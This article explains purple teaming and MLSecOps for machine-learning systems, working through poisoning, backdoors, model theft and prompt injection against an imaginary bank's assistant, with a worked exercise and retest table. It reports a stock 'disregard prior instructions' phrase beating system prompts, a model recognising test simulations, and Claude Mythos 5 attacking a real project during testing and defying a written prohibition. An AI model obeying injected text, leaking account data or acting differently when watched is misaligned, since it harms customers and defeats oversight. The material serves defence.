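# Purple teaming and MLSecOps: securing machine-learning systems in production

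## Production machine learning and the teams that attack and defend it

Purple teaming and MLSecOps are practices for protecting machine-learning systems in production. Purple teaming brings attackers and defenders together to work on the same attacks, and MLSecOps builds security checks into the pipeline that trains, releases and monitors a model. Both come from ordinary computer security, which mostly protects code. A machine-learning model's behaviour also depends on data, some of which usually comes from people its developers don't know.

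### What a model in production consists of

A model is in production when customers, staff or other software act on its outputs. The model is a file of numbers, called parameters, which training code has adjusted until the outputs fit a collection of examples. *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning* summarises a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google, which pointed out that machine-learning code makes up only a small fraction of a real system. Other software collects and checks the data. A serving interface passes new inputs to the model and returns its answers, while monitoring records how both change over time. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers, adds configuration, resource management and records that link each model version to the data and pipeline run that produced it.

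A bank might run two such systems. The first, a fraud classifier, scores each payment, holds the suspicious ones, and retrains every week on customers' reports of payments they did not make. The second is an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text to predict the next words, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions in plain language. The assistant reads the bank's incoming email and can look up accounts to answer it.

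*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, calls systems like the classifier "predictive AI" and systems like the assistant "generative AI". Predictive systems get less press coverage, but they still made up most industrial applications in March 2025.

The bank trains the classifier itself, on its own records. The assistant's model more likely comes from a supplier, and the bank adds the rest: a system prompt (standing instructions that the software places ahead of each request), a search function that fetches relevant documents, some filters, and the account lookup. Many of the assistant's parts are therefore outside the model, and Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that testers have to cover the whole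 application.

### From DevOps to continuous training

For a long time, one group wrote software and another ran it. DevOps joined the two and automated the path from a programmer's change to a running service. Continuous integration merges and tests each change as it arrives. Continuous delivery packages the tested result so it can be released at short notice.

The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* describes how teams at first kept treating security as a checkpoint at the end of a release, while the new tooling gave attackers new targets such as misconfigured cloud resources and unvetted open-source packages. A flaw introduced early in a project could go unnoticed until deployment, when it was more dangerous and more expensive to fix. DevSecOps moved the checks earlier, into design, coding and testing. Automated tools scan the code and its dependencies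 as part of the build, and developers share responsibility for security, which used to belong to a separate department.

MLOps applies DevOps practices to machine learning, with some changes that Google Cloud sets out. Continuous integration must test data and models as well as code. Continuous delivery deploys a whole training pipeline, which then deploys the models it produces. Machine learning also adds continuous training, which has no counterpart in ordinary software. The pipeline retrains the model on new data and releases the result automatically. Retraining is needed because a model trained on last year's payments becomes less accurate as fraudsters change their methods and customers change their spending. It may start on a schedule (daily, weekly or monthly), when new data arrive, when performance drops, or when the data shift noticeably.

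One turn of the loop at the bank runs roughly like this:

1. The pipeline gathers the week's payments and reports and checks that they have the expected format.
2. It trains a new classifier and scores it on payments that it kept out of training.
3. It compares those scores with the scores of the classifier now in service.
4. If the new classifier does better, it receives a small share of live payments, which engineers call a canary release, and then all of them.
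5. Monitoring tracks the results until the next week's data start the loop again.

Google Cloud says that businesses just starting to use machine learning commonly rely on a fully manual process and release a new model version only a couple of times a year.

The first step of the loop contains a security problem. Google Cloud advises engineers to stop the pipeline when data arrive in the wrong format, but to treat a significant change in the data's statistics as a reason to retrain. This is sensible when the change reflects the real world, but it also means that an attacker who shifts the statistics by tampering with the data can trigger retraining on the tampered records.

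### Red teams and blue teams

The colours of red and blue teams come from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian side and red ones for the enemy. Verma and colleagues date red teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes the colour red to its association with the Soviet Union. The colours may have come from the Prussian game and the term "red teaming" from the Cold War. Red seems to have stood for whoever the enemy was. In one Pentagon war game about Vietnam, the red side at times included players for China, North Vietnam and the Viet Cong as well as the Soviet Union.

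Computer security adopted the idea in stages. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s groups of hired experts called "tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations. The agency also acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, a US Defense Department exercise in June 1997 that included mock cyber attacks. After 2001, red teams began testing buildings and people as well as computers, for example by trying to walk past reception or persuade an employee to reveal a password.

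Today, a red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. It needs that permission because it uses the same methods as criminals. A blue team is the group of people who protect the running system, detect attacks on it and respond to them.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Two communities now use the name but test different things. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the system around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reviewed published work and found that cyber red teams covered more stages of an attack than AI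 red teams did, but none of the papers reported a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. At the bank, one team would therefore try to get forbidden answers from the assistant and another would try to break into the network, but neither would check whether an email can make the assistant open somebody's account.

### The main attacks

The attacks possible against a model depend on what the attacker can access. Some require the ability to change the training data or the model file, while others require only the interface that every customer uses.

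**Data poisoning** is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam classifier, so that later malicious mail would get through. They also list attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. In all three cases, the attackers acted after the model's release and relied on it continuing to learn from the data it received. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

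**Adversarial examples** are inputs that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. In the research literature, the attacker usually computes the alteration from the gradient of the model's error, but criminals seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector was uncertain about. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. The sample includes only cases where the detector was uncertain, so it can't be used to estimate how many pages fooled the detector outright, but the finding suggests that a red team should try simple alterations first.

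**Model theft** means copying a model by querying it many times and training a second model on its answers. Attackers generally can't recover the exact original, but they seldom need to. Researchers who wanted to evade the email filter of the security company Proofpoint trained an imperfect copy, called a shadow model, and used what they learned from studying it against the real filter.

**Extraction of training data** exploits models' tendency to memorise. Given the opening words of a passage from its training data, a language model will sometimes reproduce the rest word for word, including email addresses and phone numbers. Researchers recovered fragments of New York Times articles by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue from its own output. Attackers can extract more of a record when they already know more about it.

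**Malicious model files** contain harmful code or tampered parameters before the victim loads them. OpenSSF gives the example of an attacker who publishes an altered version of a pre-trained model on a public model hub, where other developers download it and adapt it to their own tasks. Further training does not reliably make such a file safe. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (additional training for a particular use) and safety training. Developers also cannot check a model's parameters for suspicious passages by reading them, as they can with source code.

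**Prompt injection** is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. The attacker can type the text into a chat window or plant it in a document or web page that the model will read later. In their simplest example, an assistant inside an email program opens a message containing an instruction to forward certain other emails to the attacker. A more harmful version instructs the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the user's address book.

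### Where the bank is exposed

Poisoning is the natural way to attack the fraud classifier, because customers' reports determine its training labels. The pipeline labels a payment as fraud if somebody reports it and as legitimate otherwise. Suppose a gang opens a few dozen accounts, moves money among them in the pattern it means to use later, and reports none of the payments. Each week the pipeline adds those payments to the training data as legitimate, and after enough weeks the classifier may let the pattern pass. The gang then uses the pattern with stolen accounts. The bank's quality check could easily miss this, since the payments it holds out for testing carry the same false labels. OpenSSF lists a gradual attack of this kind as model skewing, and warns that legitimate-looking samples can shift a model over several retraining cycles without triggering drift alarms.

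The gang can also leave the training data alone and vary the amount, hour or payee until a payment clears, which creates an adversarial example by hand. Each attempt is also a query, because the gang learns whether the bank held the payment, and with enough answers it could build a rough copy of the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A bank is a harder target than that figure implies, because each query requires a real payment and leaves a record that the blue team can search. Extraction is a smaller worry here, since outsiders see only whether a payment went through. Prompt injection does not apply to a classifier that reads payment fields and follows no instructions.

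The order of concern reverses for the assistant. Anyone who knows the bank's email address can send text to the model. A message might contain a question about opening hours and, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up a named customer and include the balance in the reply. The attacker needs no password because the assistant already has permission to read accounts. Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim of such an attack is often the system's legitimate user. The system prompt can also leak. In one study they cite, a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

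The remaining threats to the assistant depend on choices the bank makes. If it downloads a model from a public hub, the file may be malicious. If it fine-tunes the model on old correspondence, outsiders could poison the model through the letters they send, and attackers may be able to extract customers' details from it. Theft of the underlying model is mostly a risk for the supplier.

No defence against any of these attacks has been proven to work on the models in common use. Vassilev and colleagues write that engineers adopt many of the available measures because these measures appear to work in practice, and that a new technique may defeat them. The bank's classifier also changes, so next week's model will be different from the one on which its staff tested a fix. The bank therefore has to work out how its attackers and defenders can learn enough from each other that an attack leads to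 a working defence, and how a pipeline that keeps rebuilding its models can retain what they learned.

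## What purple teaming is and what it is not

People use the term "purple teaming" loosely. *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024), a review of computing in biology, describes it as a combination of red and blue teams "for a comprehensive security assessment". *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) groups purple teams with red, blue and green ones under the name "Chroma Teaming". Almost any exercise with an attacker and a defender would fit descriptions this broad, even if the system had the same weaknesses afterward.

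### Four conditions

SCYTHE, which sells software for imitating attackers, gives a stricter definition in its free guide, *Purple Team Exercise Framework v2 (PTEFv2)* (2021). It calls a purple team exercise a "full knowledge" assessment. The red team shows and explains each attack as it happens, and the defenders show how they detect and respond to it. If a quick adjustment would make the attack easier to see, the defenders make the adjustment and the red team repeats the attack.

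Purple teaming, then, is joint work by red and blue teams on the same attacks, with shared information, until they have changed the defence and retested it. That gives four conditions:

1. The teams share a goal. They agree beforehand which attacks to work on, and both want a better defence to come out of it.
2. The defenders can see the attacks. They know what the red team is doing and when, and can compare it with their telemetry, the logs and signals that the running system records for them.
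3. The defence changes. When an attack gets through or goes unnoticed, somebody alters a filter, a permission, the instructions that staff follow, or a detection rule (a written condition on telemetry that raises an alert).
4. The red team repeats the attack against the changed system.

An outsider can check all four because each leaves a record: a plan, a shared log of attacks with times, an entry in the change history, and a second test result. If the attack works again in the second test, the teams know their fix failed and carry on.

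Regulators ask for less. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs security tests at the EU's most important banks and other financial firms, defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". The firm must afterwards submit a plan that gives a root cause, a remedy and a responsible person for every finding, but the plan does not have to include a repeat of the attack. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) accepts anything from a tabletop discussion to a technical test. A discussion can be useful, but it can't show that a fix works.

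### Neighbouring practices

A penetration test searches for technical flaws and usually ends with a list of them. The European Commission notes that such tests often examine one system in isolation and do not assess a full attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology. A penetration tester at the bank would list the ways into the email assistant, but would usually leave others to check whether the blue team noticed the test.

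SCYTHE also notes that a software vulnerability is either open or closed, and a patch can close it, whereas an attacker's technique, such as sending a persuasive email, remains available whatever the defenders do. A purple exercise therefore measures how well the defences work against an attack, for example whether the system logged it, whether an alert followed, and how long the response took.

In a covert red-team test, the defenders do not know they are being tested. SCYTHE's *Why you should embrace purple team today* calls this a "zero-knowledge" assessment, although senior managers and a few trusted staff do know. The Commission defines the blue team, for its tests, as defenders who are unaware of the test. In a purple exercise, the red team does not need to hide and can use simpler tools.

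Model evaluation usually means running a fixed set of questions or tasks and counting the failures. Verma and colleagues distinguish red teaming from the usual evaluations of trustworthiness and bias. A red team plays an adversary, so it can change its approach after seeing how the system responds. Teams can use an evaluation as part of a retest, but an evaluation alone involves no defenders.

A bug bounty is a payment a company offers to outsiders who report flaws. The outsiders choose their own targets and work separately, and the company normally hears of an attack only after it has worked. Some companies ask the finder to check the repair, which brings a bounty closer to purple teaming, but the defenders still have not watched the attack.

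Violet teaming is the hardest practice to separate from purple teaming. *Computing in the Life Sciences* describes it as pairing red and blue teams to build systems that reduce harm and increase benefit, using the same technology that creates the risk. In biology, for example, one AI model might screen the genetic or protein sequences that another produces and hold back the harmful ones. This description gives violet teaming a wider aim than purple teaming and a preferred tool. Majumdar and colleagues describe it more simply, as combining red teaming's ability to find risks with blue teaming's search for solutions, which is hard to distinguish from purple teaming. A violet project would also be a purple one if a red team attacked the screening model, the defenders used details of the attack to improve it, and the red team tried again.

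### Hard cases

Suppose the bank's red team attacks the assistant in March and delivers its report in April. The defenders saw nothing at the time, so the exercise fails the second condition. Yet SCYTHE's *The Purple Team* describes something similar as "fairly standard" purple teaming. In that version, the blue team reads the report, searches its logs for traces of the attack and makes repairs, and the red team then repeats the same campaign under the same conditions. This seems to qualify as purple teaming once the two teams begin working through the attack together. If nobody repeats the attack, the exercise was a red-team test with some follow-up.

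SCYTHE criticizes this method as slow because every failed repair means another round of handovers. The delay matters more for a model that is regularly retrained. By the time the blue team opened a month-old report on the bank's fraud classifier, the pipeline might have replaced the classifier four times.

Adversarial training is not purple teaming on its own, because no defenders take part. A program generates adversarial examples, and the training code teaches the model to answer them correctly. This involves an attack, a change, and often a second test, but nobody who monitors the live system learns what the attack looks like in the logs. If the improved model fails, there will be no detection rule to catch the attack. A purple team can still choose adversarial training as a fix. Automated red and blue agents are harder to classify, because the blue agent may also do the detecting.

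At a small company, the only security engineer may attack the assistant, write a filter and attack again, all in one day. This meets the four conditions, so it counts as purple teaming. It is weak evidence about detection, though, because the engineer knows exactly which log line to look for. The engineer also knows how the filter works and may unconsciously repeat the attacks it was written to stop. Asking a colleague to do the retest would help with both problems.

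In December 2023 Meta, which develops the Llama language models, launched Purple Llama, a set of tools that a purple team could use. The first release contained CyberSecEval, a set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, a model that checks the text entering and leaving another model for unsafe content. Meta took the name from purple teaming, arguing that generative AI needs both attack and defence. CyberSecEval belongs on the red side and Llama Guard on the blue side, but a developer can install both without anyone attacking the filter, improving it and attacking it again, as a purple team would.

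### The case for working jointly

The main argument for an open exercise is speed. Under the Commission's rules, the covert phase of a test lasts at least 12 weeks, and the blue team normally learns of the test only when that phase ends. The testers then have four weeks to write their report. If they sent a successful phishing email on the first day, the defenders might wait three months to hear about it and longer to read the details. In an open exercise, the defenders hear about it immediately, while the logs are recent and the person who wrote the email is available to answer questions.

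Joint work should also help each side understand the other. The ECB expects testers to explain their tactics and objectives thoroughly, and warns that differences in knowledge can make this harder. The problem is probably worse with AI systems, because security analysts may never have seen a prompt injection and data scientists may never have read a security log.

Supporters also hope that joint work will leave fewer unread reports, but there is little evidence for this. SCYTHE asserts, on its page for the fourth version of its *Purple Team Exercise Framework*, that most purple team exercises "produce findings, not outcomes", because teams write a report and file it away. SCYTHE sells help with this problem and gives no figures. If it is right, having the two teams work together has not been enough, which is a good reason to insist on a change and a retest. Majumdar and colleagues likewise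 argue that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless organisations track each issue, fix the important ones and check that the fixes cause no new problems.

### Lost surprise and the CISA tests

The European Commission's reason for keeping tests secret is that security staff who knew of one would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Defenders know about a purple exercise in advance, so it can show that they are able to catch an attack, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would catch one on an ordinary day, among all their other work.

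Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the red team of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) got into a government organisation and a water organisation, both of which had asked for a test. CISA published a comparison of the two tests in August 2026 without naming either organisation.

At the government organisation, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address, took over several workstations, gained higher privileges and reached sensitive business systems without being stopped. It could even read the emails of staff in the security operations centre, which watches for attacks, and saw them receive low- and medium-severity alerts about its activity, but the staff did not respond. CISA found that thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, had obscured the real alerts, and it also blamed poor communication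 between departments.

At the water organisation, three users clicked on a malicious link. The defenders examined the resulting alerts and cut off the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

The government organisation's security tools had therefore worked, at least in part. In an open exercise, an analyst who knew that a phishing email had just arrived would probably have found the alert, and the teams might have recorded a successful detection. Only a covert test showed that the alert would go unanswered. The bank could have the same problem with its assistant if the system records every account lookup in a log that nobody reads.

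The water organisation did less well than this contrast suggests. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, quotes CISA as saying its team achieved "full domain compromise" in both places, meaning control of the central system that manages accounts and permissions. At the water organisation, this happened after the defenders blocked the first attempt. Staff who knew about the test then gave the red team a machine with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. From there, the red team reached business systems and cloud resources, and the defenders caught it again at a gateway near the industrial equipment.

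Both organisations had also underestimated the risks in their cloud systems, and neither had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens, which let an intruder stay logged in. Both were volunteers, and two organisations are too few to show how common these failures are.

The usual answer to the objection about surprise is to run both kinds of test. The ECB states that purple teaming is not meant to replace the confidential phase. In the EU's scheme, the covert test comes first, and within ten weeks of its end both sides must replay their actions and hold a purple exercise. CISA has also used this order, first measuring how long an intruder could remain in a network and then working directly with the defenders.

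A covert test can become an open one partway through, but only as a last resort, such as when the defenders have uncovered the test and no cover story would convince them otherwise, or when a real attack begins at the same time. In one arrangement, which the ECB calls "catch-and-release", the defenders report what they have detected, the testers confirm that it was theirs, and the defenders release the machine they blocked so that the test can continue.

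Some practitioners prefer the opposite order. Two, writing for the training company SANS, would start with a purple exercise to establish basic detection and get the teams working together, and only then try a stealthy attack. SCYTHE recommends purple exercises both to prepare for a covert test and to replay one. Starting with a purple exercise seems sensible for a blue team that has never seen a prompt injection, since a covert test would mostly confirm the suspicion that the team would miss it. A team that believes its detection works would learn more from a covert test.

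### Independence and the choice of attacks

A red team that works beside the blue team every week may lose some independence. Its members may not want to report that a colleague's fix is poor, and they may come to share the defenders' assumptions about what an attacker would try.

To limit conflicts of interest, the European Commission bars the specialists who research likely attackers and propose scenarios from doing blue-team work for the same firm at the same time. A firm that uses its own staff as testers must have a policy for assessing their conflicts of interest and bring in outside testers for every third test. These rules suggest a reply to the objection, because outsiders can take part in joint work too. In the EU scheme, the testers who ran the covert attack also take part in the purple exercise. At the other extreme, SCYTHE offers a service in which its own operators run both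 sides. That may be convenient for a firm with few security staff, but it would do well to have someone else check the results.

The choice of attacks is a more serious problem, because teams that want to finish with a working defence have a reason to pick attacks they can fix. SCYTHE's 2021 guide comes close to recommending this. It advises that techniques the organisation does not block or prevent "will provide little value in the exercise", although organisers may include one to draw attention to it. According to the guide, the ideal techniques are ones that existing tools may log or raise an alert about.

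This advice makes sense for training analysts, who need something to look at, but for AI systems it could leave out the most important attacks. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. A bank that followed the advice literally might practise on crude hidden-text emails and never try the subtler ones its filter misses.

SCYTHE replies that the attacks should come from research into what real attackers are doing to similar organisations. The Commission requires its covert tests to include at least three scenarios, and no more than one may depart from known threats. Both rules steer teams away from choosing attacks that are convenient to fix, though neither removes the temptation. The bank could also list the attacks the teams considered but left out, with reasons, so that a manager can see whether "no known fix" appears too often.

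### Testing the model and testing the system

Even a well-run purple exercise can miss the main danger if the red team attacks the wrong part of the system. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams focus too narrowly on the model, and they want red teaming to be an exercise in thinking critically about the whole project.

One proposal divides red teaming into two levels. Macro-level, or system, red teaming covers seven stages of a project's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During maintenance, it checks whether false alarms are hiding real incidents, as happened at CISA's government organisation. At retirement, it looks for sensitive data left in old backups. Micro-level, or model, red teaming looks for the model's limits and for inputs that cause unexpected behaviour.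 Findings should pass in both directions, so that a weakness in the model prompts a review of the system's risks, and knowledge of how people use the system determines which weaknesses to test for.

The bank's assistant shows why the split is useful. A model-level test finds that the assistant follows instructions in white text, and the obvious response is to train or filter against white text. A system-level test finds that an email from an unverified sender can trigger a lookup of any customer's account. Restricting those lookups limits the damage even when the next injection succeeds against the model.

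Majumdar and colleagues also want a dedicated blue team to work with the red team from a system's development to its retirement. That is close to purple teaming, although they mention purple teaming only briefly, as one of several recent methods in computer security.

Model-level testing makes sense for a supplier whose model goes into thousands of products. The supplier can't inspect each product, but a flaw in the model may affect them all, and the supplier can repair the model while the bank usually can't. Some of the narrow focus that Majumdar and colleagues criticise may therefore reflect a reasonable division of labour. The bank still has to test more than the model, because only the bank decides which accounts the assistant can open.

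Majumdar and colleagues' proposal also assumes that methods from computer security will transfer to AI, but they acknowledge that this may not hold because AI systems behave probabilistically. An assistant that ignores a malicious instruction once may follow it on the tenth attempt, or after a small change of wording, so a single successful retest is weak evidence that a fix works. SCYTHE is already attempting the transfer in its *Purple Team Exercise Framework V4*, which adds guidance on attacks against training pipelines and model interfaces, drawing on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The catalogue can help a team choose its attacks, but the team still has to decide how many times to repeat each one before trusting the fix.

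## Running a joint exercise on an AI system, step by step

The bank in this example and its results are imaginary. Its email assistant is a good subject for a first purple exercise because anyone can send it text and it has permission to open accounts. The exercise follows the usual purple team procedure, with some changes because the assistant's answers vary from run to run and its attackers write in ordinary English.

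### Choosing the attack

The red and blue teams start by agreeing on one scenario, the earlier example of an email about opening hours that hides a request for a named customer's balance. The attack takes almost no effort to try, and its result is easy to judge because the balance either leaves the bank or doesn't. With a vaguer goal, such as making the assistant misbehave, the teams could argue about whether the attack had worked.

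They then map the scenario to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue that sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's immediate purpose) and technique (the method). Hiding the text falls under LLM Prompt Obfuscation, and getting the model to follow it is the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection. The account lookup is AI Agent Tool Invocation, and sending the balance out in a reply is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. MITRE adds and renames entries, so the teams note which version they used.

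The mapping gives data scientists and security analysts a shared vocabulary, and after several exercises it shows which techniques they have not yet tried. The teams still have to design the tests themselves, since a single entry can cover thousands of different emails.

### Scope, roles and stop conditions

The teams attack a copy of the assistant that has the same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions as the live one. The customers in its account database are invented, and its mail server delivers only to addresses the bank owns.

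A copy can mislead, though. Malicious software often checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and behaves well if it is, and Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that a language model could do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left one model out of part of their analysis because it recognised too often that it was in a simulation. The bank can reduce the risk by giving its invented customers believable names and histories. It can also finish with a few runs on the live assistant, using the accounts of staff who have agreed to this.

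The red team writes the emails and the blue team's analysts watch the alerts. The engineers who maintain the assistant also need to be there, because they control its prompt, filters and tools. The bank should also tell someone at the model's supplier about the exercise. Otherwise the supplier might mistake the test for real abuse and suspend the bank's access, or update the model between the first run and the retest, which would make the two hard to compare.

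The supplier may also be able to explain results that the bank can't. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated why Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked a real software project during a test. They found that the model often carried out attacks that it called harmful when asked about them separately. They suspected that its safety training had carried over unevenly to long tasks, but wrote that checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

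Finally, the teams agree in writing when to stop. At the bank, they stop if, among other things, a real customer's record is opened, a reply reaches an outside address, the live service slows down, or there is any sign of a real attack. One named person can halt the exercise without asking anybody, and tests the off switch before the first email goes out. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), is for organisations that test AI agents on security work. It recommends testing the shutdown and using credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke.

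### What the defenders log

Before anyone attacks, the defenders write down what trace each step should leave and in which log. If they can't name a log for some step, they have found a gap without sending a single email. For an assistant like the bank's, they need at least these records:

- the complete prompt, exactly as the model received it, including the system prompt and the email;
- the documents that the search function retrieved, with their source and the date of their last change;
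- every tool call, with what the assistant asked for and what came back;
- the identities involved, meaning who sent the email, whether the mail system verified the sender, and on whose behalf the assistant acted;
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the filters, without which nobody can reproduce the result.

All of them should share one identifier so that an analyst can trace a suspicious lookup back to the email that caused it.

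Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much longer list in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They divide an application's work into eight stages, from the user's request to the final answer, and suggest what to record for each of 14 kinds of threat. They would record each retrieved document's identifier, its rank in the search results and its hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does). An analyst can then notice that somebody has altered a document, or that the same document keeps turning up before safety violations. They would also check that each field in a tool's output has the expected type and length, since a long sentence in a yes-or-no field may well be an instruction. Finally, they would record where outside text ends up in the prompt, because models tend to give more weight to whatever comes last.

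Some of these signals would suit the bank better than others. Zhang and colleagues treat commanding language in a tool's output as a strong sign of an attack, which makes sense for a tool that returns structured data. But the bank's assistant reads letters from customers, and most of them ask the bank to do something, so commanding language is a weaker sign there. Counting invisible characters, which they also suggest, would not catch white text on a white background, because the characters are ordinary and only the formatting hides them. To catch it, the bank has to compare the text the model receives with the text a person would see on screen.

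Logging complete prompts creates a privacy risk. Customers write to their bank about debts, illnesses and divorces, and the log stores all of this along with whatever the assistant looked up. The log is a second copy of some of the bank's most private data, open to analysts who previously had no reason to read customers' messages. An intruder who gained access to it could read that data without having to trick the assistant.

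The bank can limit the damage in several ways, each of which makes the logs less useful. It can store hashes instead of documents, but then an analyst can't read any injection the documents contain. It can delete full text after a month and keep only the record of tool calls, but then it loses the evidence of any attack discovered later. It can also restrict who sees unredacted text. When AISI and Anthropic studied the Mythos 5 transcripts, they let a few researchers at each organisation read the originals and gave a larger group redacted copies. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the originals, so the bank should probably let at least one or two analysts see unredacted text. The exercise itself mostly avoids the problem because its customers are invented.

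### Running the attack in the open

The red team announces and sends the first email while the analysts watch their screens. For each step of the attack, the teams record one of four results:

- **Prevented:** a control stopped the step.
- **Detected:** an alert reached an analyst.
- **Logged only:** the records contain a trace, but no alert followed.
- **Missed:** the step left no trace that an analyst could use.

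The teams should record both whether the system prevented each step and whether it detected it. If the system blocks an attacker without alerting anyone, the attacker can keep trying for weeks.

A language model's output varies, unlike the result of a test command in an ordinary network exercise, which is usually the same each time. The software normally picks each word partly at random, so the red team sends the same email 20 times. In the bank's first run, the model obeys the hidden instruction in 7 of the 20. With only one email, the team would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing the attack fail.

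Hostile text is also hard to recognise. A network analyst can often identify an attack by a known malicious file or address, but this attack is a polite email from an unfamiliar address. The assistant's actions are a better clue. It opened the account of a customer unconnected to the sender, and a detection rule can look for that however the email is worded.

The first run left an incomplete record. The mail server kept the original messages but raised no alert. The assistant's own log kept only the visible text, so an analyst who opened it found a question about opening hours followed by an unexplained lookup. The account database recorded all seven lookups, but under a shared identity the assistant uses for everything, so nothing connected them to an email. A tool that scans outgoing mail raised an alert about the balances, but only after the replies had been sent.

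### Choosing a fix

On a network, the fix is often a patch or a changed setting. The bank has more ways to fix an AI system, and they differ a good deal in cost and delay.

The quickest fix is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to treat emails as information and never as instructions. An engineer can do this in an hour, but it is a weak defence. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the Mythos 5 attack in a simulation and added a section to the model's working notes telling it not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. That figure doesn't carry over to the bank, because the prohibition was in a summary of earlier work, where such rules do not usually appear, and the model was pursuing its own task rather than obeying an outsider. But the replays show that a model can disregard a plainly worded prohibition. ASD also cautions against relying only on prompts or on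 a model's built-in safeguards.

A filter takes longer, perhaps a few days. It might strip hidden text from incoming mail, or pass each message to a second model that looks for instructions. This delays every email slightly, and some legitimate ones are held for a person to check. Attackers can also rephrase their instructions. Williams-King and colleagues argue that developers usually patch the trick that worked and leave many similar ones open. Requests that a model refused in plain English sometimes got through in another language or a simple encoding. They also report that one short phrase, telling the model to disregard what came before, defeated system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

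They blame the same mixing of instructions and data that makes prompt injection possible, and compare it with a long-standing weakness of the programming languages C and C++. Programs in those languages can confuse the user's data with the program's own, and decades of defences have not ended the resulting attacks. Using languages that do not allow the error has worked better. The analogy is imperfect, since nobody can yet swap a language model for one that is immune to injection, but it still suggests that the bank should spend less effort on recognising hostile emails and more on limiting what a successful one can do.

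The engineers can narrow the assistant's permissions by rewriting the lookup tool so that it opens only the verified sender's account, regardless of the model's output. This may take a week or two, and it makes the assistant less useful, because it can no longer give account information to a customer writing from a new address or to a daughter managing her father's money. An attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox would still pass the check.

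Retraining the model is the slowest option for the assistant. The bank would have to persuade the supplier to do it and wait weeks or months. It would then have to repeat all its other tests, because new training can change answers that had nothing to do with the attack. Retraining the fraud classifier is routine, but finding the poisoned records to remove beforehand is hard.

In the exercise, the bank changes the prompt, adds a filter for hidden text and restricts the lookups. It holds back any reply that would give account data to an unverified sender. It also fixes the logs so that they record the full prompt and link each lookup to an email.

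### Retesting with variants

The red team writes four variants of the original email with the same goal, because resending only the original would mostly test whether the filter removes white text. One variant hides the instruction in another language, one states it openly in the tone of a business letter, one puts it in an attached image, and one splits it across two messages in the same thread. The team sends the original and each variant 20 times.

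| Attack step and ATLAS technique | Trace it should leave | First run (20 emails) | Change | Retest (100 emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with an instruction arrives (LLM Prompt Obfuscation) | Original message; whether the sender is verified | Logged only | Strip hidden text and raise an alert | Hidden text (40 emails): prevented and detected. Others (60): logged only |
| Model obeys the instruction (LLM Prompt Injection) | Complete prompt; model version | Missed; obeyed in 7 of 20 | Log the complete prompt; add a sentence to the system prompt | Logged only; obeyed in 9 of the 60 that got through |
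| Assistant tries to open another customer's account (AI Agent Tool Invocation) | Lookup, with the email's identifier and sender | Logged only; 7 accounts opened | Allow only the verified sender's account; raise an alert on refusal | Prevented and detected; all 9 refused |
| Reply carries the balance out (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) | Outgoing text; recipient | Detected, after 7 replies had left | Hold replies with account data for unverified senders | Prevented and detected, in a separate test |

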